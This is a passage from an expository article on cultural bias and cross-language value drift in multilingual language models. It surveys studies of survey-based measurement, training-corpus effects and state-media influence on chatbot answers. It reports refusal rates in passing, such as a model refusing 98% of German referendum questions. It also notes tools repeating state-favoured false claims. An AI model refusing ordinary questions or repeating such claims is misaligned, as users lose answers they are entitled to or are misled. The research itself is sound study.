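# Cultural bias and blurred value positions in multilingual language models

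## Biased, unstable and hedged answers: the basic distinctions

A large language model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from vast amounts of text and uses them to write. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people ask them questions in dozens of languages. Many of these questions have factual answers, but others are contested value questions, such as whether abortion is justifiable or whether grown children owe care to their parents. Informed people and whole societies disagree on such questions because they weigh values differently. Researchers who study cultural bias in multilingual models examine whose answers a model gives to these questions, and whether its answers stay the same across languages and repeated attempts.

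Christina Walker and Joan Timoneda of Purdue University gave ChatGPT politically sensitive prompts in different languages. Its answers on abortion were more conservative in Polish than in Swedish, as Notes from Poland reported in *ChatGPT more conservative in Polish finds academic study* (2025). Walker and Timoneda attribute the difference to the training text. Most Polish text comes from Poland, where views on abortion are among the most conservative in Europe, while most Swedish text comes from Sweden, where they are among the most liberal.

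Newer models show similar gaps. *Do frontier LLMs still express different values in different languages?*, a small test from March 2026, had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and two smaller models score topics from 0 to 100 for their value to society. Abortion generally scored lower in Arabic than in the other languages, while scores for democracy and free speech varied comparatively little. The test covered only four languages, and its author warns that translation does not preserve meaning perfectly.

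A gap like this could reflect what Poles and Swedes believe, or it could come from the wording of one prompt or from chance. Telling these explanations apart requires an outline of how developers build a model, and then some vocabulary.

### From corpus to assistant

Developers begin with a corpus of web pages, books, encyclopaedias and other text in many languages, but often mainly in English, as Aksoy (2024) notes in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*. In pretraining, the model reads this text in small pieces called tokens. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more likely. Nobody labels any opinion as right, but if most sentences about abortion in the corpus lean one way, continuations that lean that way become more probable. The model uses the same internal numbers for all languages,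 so patterns learned from English can help with Farsi. However, Aksoy notes that languages also compete for the model's limited capacity, and the model may learn those with little text less well.

The result is a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers to instructions. In preference optimisation, which follows, a human or an automated rater picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. One method, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), usually relies on a separate reward model, which learns to predict the raters' choices and then scores the assistant's answers. DPO (direct preference optimisation) learns from the pairs directly, without a reward model, and uses a frozen copy of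 the starting model as a reference. SimPO uses neither a reward model nor a frozen copy.

Values can enter at any of these stages, through the corpus, the example answers, the raters or the rules that raters follow. Anthropic says that each of its Claude models reflects a slightly different approach to "character training", along with many other fine-tuning decisions. Someone who sees only the finished assistant usually cannot tell which stage produced a given leaning.

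A trained model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a chatbot normally picks among these tokens partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The same question can therefore get different answers when asked twice.

### Value positions, bias and blur

A single answer is a poor guide to a model's value position. An answer's stance is the position it takes on a question, which can be support, oppose or neutral. The model's value position is the distribution of stances over repeated runs. If 20 runs give 14 answers in support, 4 opposed and 2 neutral, the value position is (0.70, 0.20, 0.10). Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, also defends this approach on philosophical grounds, arguing that evaluation should capture "distributions rather than single verdicts".

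*Polyglots or Multitudes?* (Labat, Ollion and Yvon, 2026) took questions with five answer options from a European values survey and put each one to open-weight models in 5,760 versions. The versions covered eight languages and every order of the options, with small formatting changes. The steadiest model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, gave its most common answer in only 59% of versions on average. Merging the options into agree, neutral and disagree raised that to 77%.

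Cultural bias is a systematic lean of a model's value positions toward those of some populations and away from others. It is a relation between the model and people, so nobody can establish it from the model's answers alone. A model can also answer consistently and still be biased. The magazine The Argument reports that models strongly disagree that a son's education should come before a daughter's, whether they are questioned in Hindi, Arabic, Chinese, English, French or Spanish. Many people around the world would say a son's should come first, so the models' position is biased in this sense, even though readers may well think it is right.

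A blurred value position is different from cultural bias. The model gives answers that take incompatible stances, changes its answer in response to a cue that gives no reason to change it, or hedges so much that it takes no identifiable position.

Scatter is the simplest of these. If a model answers yes in ten of twenty runs and no in the other ten, it has no settled position on the question, however confident each reply sounds. Random sampling causes some scatter, and phrasing can cause much more. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write about 74,000 passages on 14 political topics in 16 languages. They placed each neutral passage on a line between the same model's arguments for and against. About 88% of the variation was among passages with the same model, language and topic, and this variation persisted with the temperature at zero. Part of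 it does not indicate an unsettled position, since the prompts also asked for different genres and different aspects of a topic, but it is much larger than the other variation they measured.

Cross-language drift is a systematic change in value position when the same question is asked in another language. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave five models the Political Compass, a 62-item questionnaire, four times each in English, Spanish and French. On its economic axis, where negative scores mean left, GPT-3.5 moved right, from −5.7 in English to −0.9 in French, while GPT-5.2 moved left, from −5.7 to −7.4. The shifts that did not depend on a few questionnaire items were all more than twice as large as the variation between runs, so random variation does not explain them.

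A user who mentions living in Warsaw and asks what Polish law allows has given the model a reason to change its answer. It is less clear whether a switch into Polish is reason enough by itself. The switch makes it more likely that the reader is Polish, and one could argue that a locally typical answer serves that reader better. But the reader may be an emigrant or disagree with the majority view, and many languages, including Spanish and Arabic, are spoken in countries where prevailing views differ. If the question is whether abortion is justifiable at all, the language it is asked in has no bearing on the answer.

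Some apparent drift in a model's values is only a difference in grammar. After a negative question such as "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?", a "yes" can mean that it was wrong or that it wasn't, depending on the language and the construction. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (Huang, Lu and Cai, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 sol, on moral vignettes in six languages. Under a fixed rule for reading yes and no, the opening word contradicted the sentence it introduced in 31% of replies to negative questions, compared with 3% for plain ones. A researcher who counts yeses could therefore report a change in values when the model's judgment stayed the same.

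A hedged answer hides the model's position by setting out both sides, attaching conditions or declining to answer. This need not be a fault, because a developer may want the model to stay neutral on contested questions. It becomes a problem for users, and for anyone measuring the model's positions, when the model hedges inconsistently. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, asked nine models to vote on 48 Swiss federal referendums. Given only a short official summary, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the votes in German but 54% in Romansh, a language with about 60,000 regular speakers. With the full official text, refusals fell to 13%.

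### Two models in four languages

An invented example shows how bias and blur can occur separately. Suppose researchers present one statement to two models many times in each of four languages, P, Q, R and S, and know what share of each language's speakers agree with it. The last two columns give two hypothetical scenarios for the same models.

| Language | Model A agrees | Model B agrees | Speakers agree, world 1 | Speakers agree, world 2 |
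|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80% | 80% | 75% | 25% |
| Q | 80% | 60% | 60% | 45% |
| R | 80% | 40% | 45% | 60% |
| S | 80% | 20% | 25% | 75% |

Model A is stable across languages. Whether it is biased depends on the views of each population. If about 80% of people agreed in every population, it would not be biased. In both worlds of the table, its answers are close to one population's views and far from another's, and its average gap from the four populations is about 29 percentage points.

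Model B drifts by 60 points. In world 1 it follows the populations closely, with an average gap of about 4 points. In world 2 it agrees most where people agree least, and its average gap is about 36 points, larger than Model A's. Model B is the same in both worlds, so variation by itself is neither a fault nor a sign of cultural understanding. Even the close fit in world 1 could come from copying the majority opinion in each language's text, without understanding why people hold it.

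An 80% agreement rate also means different things for a population and a model. Most of the people who agree today would probably agree again tomorrow, but a model that agrees 80% of the time has a one-in-five chance of giving a single user some other answer.

Barmettler's referendums offer a rough real counterpart, though each rate there covers 48 different votes with one answer per vote. GPT-5.4 answered yes to 46% to 48% of them in each of German, French, Italian and Romansh. Mistral Large's yes rate was 17% in German, 19% in French, 38% in Italian and 82% in Romansh. The Romansh figure is unreliable because the model refused 42% of the questions in that language, which leaves about 28 answers. Counting refusals as noes would lower the figure to roughly 48%.

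To test whether such shifts followed the voters, Barmettler compared the models' German–French gaps on each vote with the gaps between German- and French-speaking cantons. He found no significant correlation, although 48 votes give limited power to detect a modest one. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, also found that one model's moral judgments varied meaningfully by language without preserving the moral differences between nations. Amayuelas and colleagues found no match with survey values beyond chance. The contrast between Polish and Swedish is evidence to the contrary, but it covers only one topic and two countries. Drift does sometimes track real populations, but it would be unwise to assume so.

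### Yardsticks for human values

Such comparisons need a record of what people believe, and most studies draw on a few surveys. The most common is the World Values Survey (WVS), which a nonprofit network of researchers has run in waves since 1981. The latest wave covers 66 countries and regions, with more than 1,000 respondents in each and over 50 translations of the questionnaire, according to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025). In one item, respondents rate whether abortion is justifiable, from 1 ("never justifiable") to 10 ("always justifiable"). Researchers often reduce such answers to one number per country. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025), which combines the WVS with its European counterpart, uses the share of respondents on the affirmative side of the scale.

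The Inglehart–Welzel map condenses WVS answers further, placing each country as a point on two axes. Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying dimensions behind many correlated answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) explains that the questions they used concern, among other things, the importance of God, national pride, and whether abortion and homosexuality are justifiable. One axis runs from traditional values, roughly religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational values, roughly the opposite. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values such as tolerance and participation.

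Geert Hofstede's dimensions come from management research. The first survey covered 116,000 IBM employees in 40 countries, as Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein (2022) recount in *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values*. The present version has 24 questions and scores countries on six dimensions:

- power distance, the acceptance of unequal power;
- individualism;
- masculinity, meaning competition and achievement over care and modesty;
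- uncertainty avoidance;
- long-term orientation;
- indulgence, as against restraint.

In psychology, moral foundations theory describes the concerns behind people's moral judgments. Its current questionnaire, the MFQ-2, has 36 items on care, equality, proportionality (reward according to contribution), loyalty, authority and purity. Aksoy explains that psychologists developed this version across 25 populations after critics said the first one fit Western, educated and rich societies best.

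A national average from any of these instruments can mislead. On the WVS abortion item, a country where half the people answer 1 and half answer 10 has the same mean, 5.5, as a country where half answer 5 and half answer 6. A model that answers 5 is close to both averages, but its answer is far from everyone's in the first country. Arora and colleagues concede that their method has a related weakness, since pairing each language with one country disregards minorities and diasporas. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) therefore compares models with Europeans by social background as well as by nation.

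### The first studies

The earliest tests used models that could not hold a conversation. In 2022 Arora and colleagues turned survey questions into fill-in-the-blank sentences, such as "Having sufficient time for personal or home life is …", and compared the probabilities of "important" and "unimportant" in 13 languages, using the pretrained models mBERT, XLM and XLM-R. The models' scores differed between cultures, but the differences correlated only weakly with the WVS and with Hofstede's scores, and none of the correlations by WVS category or Hofstede dimension was significant. Later, researchers could ask chat models survey questions almost as they would ask people. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025) summarise the comparisons of 2023 and 2024: Cao and colleagues tested one GPT model in five languages, AlKhamissi and colleagues compared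 Egypt and the United States in Arabic and English, and Tao and colleagues covered 107 countries with English prompts only. Their own study asked ten models to answer as an average person from each of 20 countries, in 20 languages. The answers for all the countries clustered near the middle of Hofstede's scales, and the models matched the United States best by a wide margin. How well they matched a country also correlated strongly with the share of web content in its main language, but the United States is so far ahead on both measures that it may account for much of that correlation.

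## How a mixed training corpus shapes the values a model expresses

The correlation with web content in Sukiennik and colleagues' study suggests that the training corpus is a source of cultural bias. But millions of people with conflicting opinions wrote that corpus, and pretraining rewards the model for predicting what all of them wrote.

Some passages in a training corpus say that a wife should obey her husband, and others disagree. If the two views are equally common and the earlier text gives no clue to which will follow, the model's best prediction is 50% for each. Usually there are clues, since a sermon differs from a feminist magazine in vocabulary, layout and sometimes language. Using these clues improves the model's predictions, so training pushes it to learn what people tend to write in each setting. It ends up expressing different views in different contexts, and nothing in pretraining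 requires it to reconcile them.

Suppose two groups of authors write equally often about some claim, and 70% of one group agree with it but only 20% of the other. In training, a prediction's loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that followed. A model that cannot tell the groups apart does best by always predicting 45% agreement, for an average loss of 0.69. A model that uses the clues to tell them apart, and predicts 70% for one and 20% for the other, has an average loss of 0.56. Because training adjusts the model to reduce loss, it favours predicting each group's rate of agreement over predicting the average for both.

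### A mixture of sources

One way to picture the outcome is to treat the model's answer as a weighted average over the kinds of source that the prompt could have come from:

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(c | prompt) × p(answer | prompt, c), summed over all sources c

Here p(c | prompt) is the weight of source c, which increases as the prompt more closely resembles text from that source. The other factor is how often that source gives the answer in question. The formula is only an illustration, since a real model stores no list of sources and the formula leaves out post-training, whose example answers are another source of values.

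Suppose two sources in the training corpus agree with a claim at rates of 0.7 and 0.2, and a prompt in English gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The model then agrees with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.65. The same question in another language looks more like the second source's text, so the weights shift to 0.3 and 0.7 and the probability falls to 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.35. The model now disagrees more often than it agrees, although the rate of agreement within each source is unchanged. At temperature zero, when the model always picks the likelier answer, it would always agree in English and always disagree in the other language.

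The model's answers can also change when the content of a source changes, even if the weight on each source stays the same. Suppose the claim is that the government rules well, and censors delete enough criticism to raise agreement in the second source from 0.2 to 0.6. The model's agreement then rises from 0.35 to 0.63 in the second language, but only from 0.65 to 0.69 in English, where that source has little weight.

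### Irrelevant context and expressed values

Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023) proposed a similar picture in *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*. They attribute a model's changeable answers to training text written from many perspectives, and object to treating the model as an individual with its own values. They call the model a superposition of perspectives, a term from quantum mechanics, where measuring a particle in a mixture of states forces it into one of them. A prompt likewise brings out one perspective. Even the choice of language does this, so no prompt is neutral.

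To test how easily perspectives shift, they gave a ChatGPT model of March 2023 (gpt-3.5-turbo-0301) two questionnaires. One was Hofstede's, with its six cultural dimensions, and the other measures ten personal values such as tradition, power and benevolence. The questions stayed the same while the surroundings changed in ways that should not matter:

- a short conversation came first, about chess, history, a poem, grammar or a joke;
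- the question appeared as a chat message, a configuration file, or code in Python, C++ or LaTeX;
- the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article on a musical genre, such as jazz or gospel, stood before the question.

Conversation topic and text format each had a statistically significant effect on all sixteen values, and the music paragraphs affected thirteen of them. For example, the model scored higher on indulgence after a conversation about jokes than after one about grammar, and lower on benevolence when a question was written in C++ than when the same question appeared in a chat. Random sampling does not explain these shifts, because Kovač and colleagues recorded only the model's most likely answer, for 50 orders of the answer options. The shifts were often larger than the changes psychologists have recorded in people over eight years of early adulthood.

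The team also deliberately tried to shift the values the models expressed. They told 16 models to answer as a person who attaches extreme importance to certain values, such as power and achievement. They scaled all scores from 0 to 1 and subtracted the average for the other values from the average for the targeted ones. On personal values, GPT-3.5 reached 0.68 and GPT-4 reached 0.52, while the base model LLaMA-65B stayed below 0.1. On Hofstede's cultural dimensions, no model exceeded 0.28. The GPT models post-trained with human feedback were among the easiest to steer, so post-training probably affects how reliably a prompt selects a perspective, even if the perspectives come from the corpus.

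These tests show that context changes a model's answers, at least in models from 2023. They cannot show that the perspectives come from the training text, because nobody varied that text, and Kovač and colleagues ask whether a model might make some of the perspectives up. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) uses the term "Machine Culture" for the regularities that data, architecture and alignment tuning produce together. It describes the resulting behaviour as "culturally legible yet internally unstable", with no beliefs behind it.

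### Adding a language to a small model

To establish that the corpus shapes the values a model expresses, researchers must train models on different corpora and keep everything else fixed. Outside researchers cannot do this with commercial models, so they train small models instead.

A multilingual model uses the same internal numbers, or parameters, for every language, so learning Chinese could change how it handles English. The mixture formula ignores this possibility because it treats the sources as separate. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos tested in *Double Trouble* (2026) whether a second language changes how a model represents English concepts. They trained 40 models of 310 million parameters each, which is tiny by current standards. Some learned only English, and others learned English together with Chinese, French, Persian, Dutch, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Indonesian or German. All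 had the same architecture, tokenizer and training recipe, and their training data came from BabyBabelLM, which is largely conversations, children's books, educational material and subtitles.

Such a model represents each word as a list of 768 numbers, or a point in 768-dimensional space. Two separately trained models orient their spaces differently, so word positions cannot be compared directly between them. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore used 3,000 common English words to find the rotation that best aligns one model's space with the other's. A rotation preserves the distances and angles within each space, so it cannot remove a real difference in how the models arrange concepts.

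They then took 1,000 other English concepts, from areas such as kinship, religion, food and law, and measured where each one falls along 50 contrasts that they had fixed in advance. These included individualism against collectivism, sacred against secular, and white against red. A wedding dress, for instance, might lie nearer to white in one model and nearer to red in another. For each contrast they averaged the gap between the two models over all 1,000 concepts. Since two English-only models with different random starting values also disagree, they subtracted this ordinary disagreement:

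Δ = (disagreement between an English-only and a bilingual model) − (average disagreement between English-only models)

A bilingual model trained for as long as an English-only model sees less English, and it has to train longer to see the same amount. The team compared the models both ways, once with the same English documents for both models and once with no documents in common.

| What the comparison holds equal | English documents | English steps: English-only / bilingual | Total steps: English-only / bilingual | Median Δ |
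|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of English | Shared | 1,500 / 1,500 | 1,500 / 3,000 | 0.16 |
| Amount of English | Separate | 1,500 / 1,500 | 1,500 / 3,000 | 0.18 |
| Total training | Shared | 3,000 / 1,500 | 3,000 / 3,000 | 0.53 |
| Total training | Separate | 3,000 / 1,500 | 3,000 / 3,000 | 0.32 |

The bilingual models differed by more than the English-only reference in all 32 comparisons (eight languages in each of four set-ups). The effect is modest, however. English-only models already differ from each other by an average of 2.26 after 1,500 steps and 3.20 after 3,000, so the second language adds roughly 7% to 17%. In each set-up, either extra training or less English is also a possible cause. The reference compares only models with equal training, so it cannot show how much of Δ comes from that cause.

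The models process text in twelve layers. Disagreement was close to zero at the input, where each word has a fixed position regardless of context. On average, it peaked in the middle layers, then fell towards the output but stayed above its starting level. The peak remained when the team fitted a new rotation at every layer and adjusted for vector length. The direction of movement depended on the language, so the same English concept could move towards opposite ends of a contrast in, for example, the Chinese and French conditions.

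A second language seems to rearrange a model's English representations in general, not just those related to values. If it were bringing its speakers' culture into the model's English, physical words, such as the names of body parts, should move less than words like "prayer". In a control test, 100 physical words moved at least as much as the main set of concepts, with an average Δ of 0.48 compared with 0.39.

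*Double Trouble* also measures representations rather than stated opinions, and Mukherjee and colleagues say they have not shown any change in what a model writes. They trained only one model per bilingual condition, so chance may account for some of the differences between languages.

### Adding state media to a small model

In another experiment, Waight, Yang and colleagues changed a model's training corpus and then asked the model questions. The experiment is one of six studies in *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, May 2026). They argue that a government that controls its country's media also shapes the text that models learn from, and so influences the answers of models whose developers it does not regulate.

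They first checked how much of this text a training corpus contains. They collected 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to scripts from the central government, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches "Xi Jinping Thought". They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus built from web crawls, for documents that share long sequences of words with any of these articles. About 3.1 million of 189 million documents (1.64%) did. The rate was between 3% and 24% for documents that mention particular political leaders and institutions, and close to the overall rate for documents about football or the weather.

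The percentages for political topics matter more than the overall one, because a model asked about the National People's Congress draws mainly on text about it, and state wording has a much larger share of that text than of the Chinese web as a whole. Developers could not easily filter out state wording by blocking official websites, because only 12% of the matching documents come from known government or news domains. Most are pages that share passages with state media without reprinting whole articles.

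Waight and colleagues also report that the matching documents outnumber those from Chinese Wikipedia by 41 to 1, but this compares copied text found anywhere on the web with pages from a single site. They made a fairer comparison by searching for text copied from Chinese Wikipedia in the same way, and state media still led by 12 to 1.

The experiment used Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta trained on very little Chinese. The team continued its pretraining in three separate runs, one on scripted news, one on other state-controlled news with similar topics and dates, and one on general Chinese web pages with state text removed. Every version then received the same short instruction training, mostly in English, so that it could answer questions. The team asked each version 144 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more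 favourable to China than the answer from a version trained without the additional Chinese text.

After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model answered Chinese prompts more favourably in almost 80% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no change. This figure doesn't measure the size of the change, which can vary from a softer adjective to a reversed answer. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the version without extra text said that it is. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that "China is a democratic country", while the version trained on 64,000 general web pages still called it autocratic.

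People in China may write more warmly about their country than foreigners do, and this may well explain part of the effect, since general Chinese text did make the answers more favourable. But scripted news had a stronger effect than unscripted news, even though both come from newspapers under state control. Differences in subject matter could account for some of that gap, because the two kinds of news were matched only roughly, by broad categories such as business or local politics.

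Scripted news had its greatest effect on answers in Chinese. Among other languages, the effect was strongest in Japanese and then Korean, both of which share some tokens with Chinese. English answers also became more favourable, but less so. This pattern resembles the invented example with the censors, in which the second language moved by 28 points and English by 4. The main results held when the team repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B. The effect on Chinese answers weakened when the team translated the instruction training into Chinese, so later training can offset some of what a model learned in pretraining.

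This is causal evidence that state media can change a model's answers, because the versions differed only in the text the team added. The experiment does not measure how large the effect is in ordinary training. Models tend to be influenced most by the text they were trained on last, and Llama 2's training data had little other Chinese text to dilute the scripted articles. A commercial model is trained on the same material mixed with far more text, and then goes through much heavier post-training. Waight and colleagues do not know how closely their experiment resembles that process.

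### From small models to commercial ones

The claim that state media influence commercial models is an inference from several kinds of indirect evidence, because nobody outside the companies can retrain GPT or Claude without state media and compare the results. Researchers have traced OLMo's moral reasoning back to its training data, which is public, but the leading companies keep their training data private.

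If a model can complete a distinctive phrase from its first half, it has probably seen the phrase in training. Waight and colleagues chose 1,000 20-word phrases typical of Chinese state media and about as many typical of other Chinese web text. In January 2025 they gave the first ten words of each to five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state media phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed the others. Commercial training data therefore very probably contain state media or copies of it, though memorising a phrase does not show that the phrase changed any opinion the model expresses.

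*Memorization Evidence*, a page on the project's website, repeats the test with ten newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and reports higher rates. Unlike the older models, the newer ones received an instruction to continue the text without comment, so some of the increase may come from the prompt.

If state media affect commercial models as they affected Llama 2, answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. In November 2023, the team asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages. They translated the answers so that each pair appeared in one language, and nine research assistants picked the more favourable answer without knowing which prompt had produced it. For 70 questions about China, the assistants chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time. For 191 questions on other subjects, they chose it 52.8% of the time,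 which is close to chance, though the Chinese prompt produced clearly more favourable answers to some of these questions and clearly less favourable answers to others.

A larger version in 2024 used 828 questions about six countries, with a language model as the judge. The answer to the Chinese prompt was more favourable to China in 73% of comparisons for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o, 69% for Claude 3 Sonnet and 88% for Claude 3 Opus. Each company's larger model had the larger gap, so it did not shrink with capability. For several models, Chinese prompts also produced more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea, but answers about the United States and Britain showed no clear pattern.

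Researchers' questions can be artificial, so the team repeated the test with questions from real users. They took 822 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 from the Chinese question-and-answer sites Baidu Zhidao and Zhihu. All the prompts mention Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. Every model again gave more favourable answers in Chinese. The team estimates, though, that only about 1.7% of Chinese conversations in WildChat open with a prompt about Chinese politics. Nearly half of the political prompts are requests for a piece of writing, such as a school essay, and about 30% are requests for information or an opinion.

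### Press freedom in 37 countries

China is a single case, and its language gap could have causes other than censorship. Waight and colleagues therefore looked for countries whose national language is spoken mostly within their borders, so that one government's media policy affects most of the text in that language. They found 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of their national language's speakers, including Turkmenistan, Vietnam, Poland and Sweden. In early 2025 they asked four GPT and Claude models 4,941 questions about these countries, their institutions and their leaders, in both English and the national language. They compared the results with Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index.

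The less free a country's press, the more often the national-language answer was more favourable than the English one. In the countries with the freest media, the two answers differed little or the national-language answer was more critical. The result held with other measures of media freedom, and largely held when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the comparison language.

The team also asked about the United States and China in the same languages, to test whether models are just less critical in languages they handle poorly, many of which belong to countries with little press freedom. The link with press freedom generally did not appear in these answers, although languages of less free countries did produce somewhat more favourable answers about China. Poor language skills alone would have affected the answers to all three sets of questions. The evidence is still correlational, though.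 Where the press is unfree, schoolbooks may also be patriotic and citizens may hesitate to criticise the government in writing, so the press freedom index may partly reflect these other pressures on what people publish.

Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an article by the research team, shows the same relationship for GPT-5.5. *Cross-National Audit*, on the project's website, extends it to other recent models. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus judged the answers in the original study. A panel of six language models judged most of the newer answers, and a single model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged those of DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. The original study scored refusals like any other answer, while the newer tests exclude every question that a model refused in either language. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of the questions and GPT-5.5 refused 2.5%. If models refuse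 the most sensitive questions, the DeepSeek result is based on less sensitive questions than the GPT-5.5 result.

### Other explanations and the authors' limits

Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each of their findings could be explained in other ways, but argue that state media influence best explains all of them together. Their argument is reasonable, but the link from training data to answers has experimental support only in the small Llama models. They also acknowledge that their two collections capture only part of what the Chinese state does to the media. For example, censorship removes critical text before anyone can crawl it, so a search for matching passages can't detect its effect.

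The study found no sign that governments had set out to influence the models. State text may matter simply because it is plentiful, consistently worded and free to copy, while many independent newspapers charge for access. A smaller test, on the vaccination schedules that health authorities publish in many countries, supports this explanation. Its results suggest that institutions other than state media can also influence a model's answers, especially in a language spoken mainly in one country.

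State media may also influence a model's answers by routes other than its training data. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, report that the company NewsGuard tested 11 AI tools on ten false claims that favour China. The tools repeated the claims in 33% of their answers in Mandarin and 24% in English. NewsGuard attributes the gap to differences in the sources and systems the tools rely on in each language. If a chatbot searches the web, state media content can reach the user through the search results even if the model wasn't trained on it.

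*Model Audit*, another page on the project's website, repeats the Chinese–English comparison with nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. All of them gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese. DeepSeek V4 Pro had one of the smaller gaps, with the Chinese answer more favourable in only 59% of comparisons, but its English answers are already strongly favourable to China and describe the legal system, for instance, as "fundamentally fair and just". Since a small gap does not show that a model is neutral, *Cross-Model Audit* compares the models with one another within each language, and DeepSeek V4 Pro is the most favourable to China in both.

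Waight and colleagues expect that companies could close the gap between languages by translating prompts behind the scenes or by extensive fine-tuning. Users would then get the same answer in every language, but state media could still have shaped it.

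## Measuring value drift across languages and separating it from noise

Waight and colleagues' comparisons show which language produced more favourable answers from a model, but not whether rewording the question within one language would have changed the answers as much. Measuring drift requires researchers to choose questions, translate and check them, put them to the model, code each answer as a stance, and compare the distributions between languages and with survey data. A mistake at any step can produce a gap that looks like drift.

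### Choosing and translating the questions

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with people's answers from many countries. It contains 2,203 questions from Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. Several later studies use it.

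However, well-known questionnaires may appear in a model's training text. New questions avoid this problem but have no human answers for comparison. For *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash write 224 short scenarios, which three experts screened. Each scenario offers two defensible courses of action that represent opposite values. Twenty models have answered them, but no people have, so the scores can rank the models but can't show which one is closest to, for example, Russians' values. Other researchers derive value axes from real conversations or use scenario-based tasks that do not ask about values directly.

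A questionnaire should also include statements worded in opposite directions. A person who agrees that all authority should be questioned will usually disagree that people should obey authority without question. Didenko and colleagues cite a test in which Meyer and colleagues gave 29 psychological questionnaires to 56 models. Scores on the two kinds of statement correlated at −0.69 to −0.82 among people but at 0.61 to 0.81 among models, so the models tended to choose the same part of the scale regardless of which way a statement was worded. If this tendency is stronger in Hindi than in English, a questionnaire worded in only one direction will show drift even when the model's values are the same in both languages.

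Drift on one topic also poorly predicts drift on others. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) had five models answer Hofstede's questionnaire on behalf of 65 countries and grouped the countries by their scores. Groupings that used only a few of the six dimensions matched the full grouping about as well as random guesses would. The same was true of real populations' scores.

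Any change of meaning in translation will look like a change in the model's values. For instance, more people will agree that children *should* support their parents than that they *must*. Durmus and colleagues had their model translate the questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, and native speakers on the team checked the translations. *RealityTest* (2026), a study of how people test whether they are talking to an AI, used back-translation. A separate translation call, with no access to the original, translated the survey back into the source language, and one of the researchers reviewed the result. Participants also answered questions about how well they understood the scenarios.

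Even a word count can reveal problems. The Russian scenarios in *GYROval* have on average 89% as many words as the English ones, but one has only 31% as many and may well have lost part of its content.

### Collecting answers and coding stances

Some researchers read the probability the model assigns to each answer option. But many commercial models return only text, so researchers must repeat the same question and count the answers. Repetition adds little information at temperature zero, where a model gives nearly the same answer every time. Didenko and colleagues collected 30 answers per scenario from most models at that setting. They calculate that treating each answer as independent would inflate the sample from 225 to 6,750 and make the standard errors about 5.5 times too small. They therefore averaged the answers to each scenario and used the scenario as the unit of analysis.

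Many models also favour an option because of its position or label. Didenko and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 picked the same position up to 92% of the time. The usual remedy is to present the options in both orders and average the results, but *GYROval* kept the order fixed after a pilot study found no substantial effect. The secular or emancipative option (emancipative meaning choice and equality over obedience) came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios that a word-based check could classify. A model that prefers second options would therefore look secular and emancipative, and if that preference were weaker in Russian, the model would look more traditional in Russian.

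When the answers are free text, a person or another model has to classify them. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 for this and checked it against human labels for 200 answers, where it was at least 99% accurate. A model that classifies English answers well may be worse at detecting irony or politeness in another language, so researchers need to repeat the check in each language.

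Counting yeses can mislead for reasons other than grammar, such as when "yes" means support more often in one language's questions than in another's. In the dataset from *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024), "yes" means support for the topic in 65% of the controversial American questions in English but only 35% of their Chinese translations.

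### Jensen–Shannon divergence and distance

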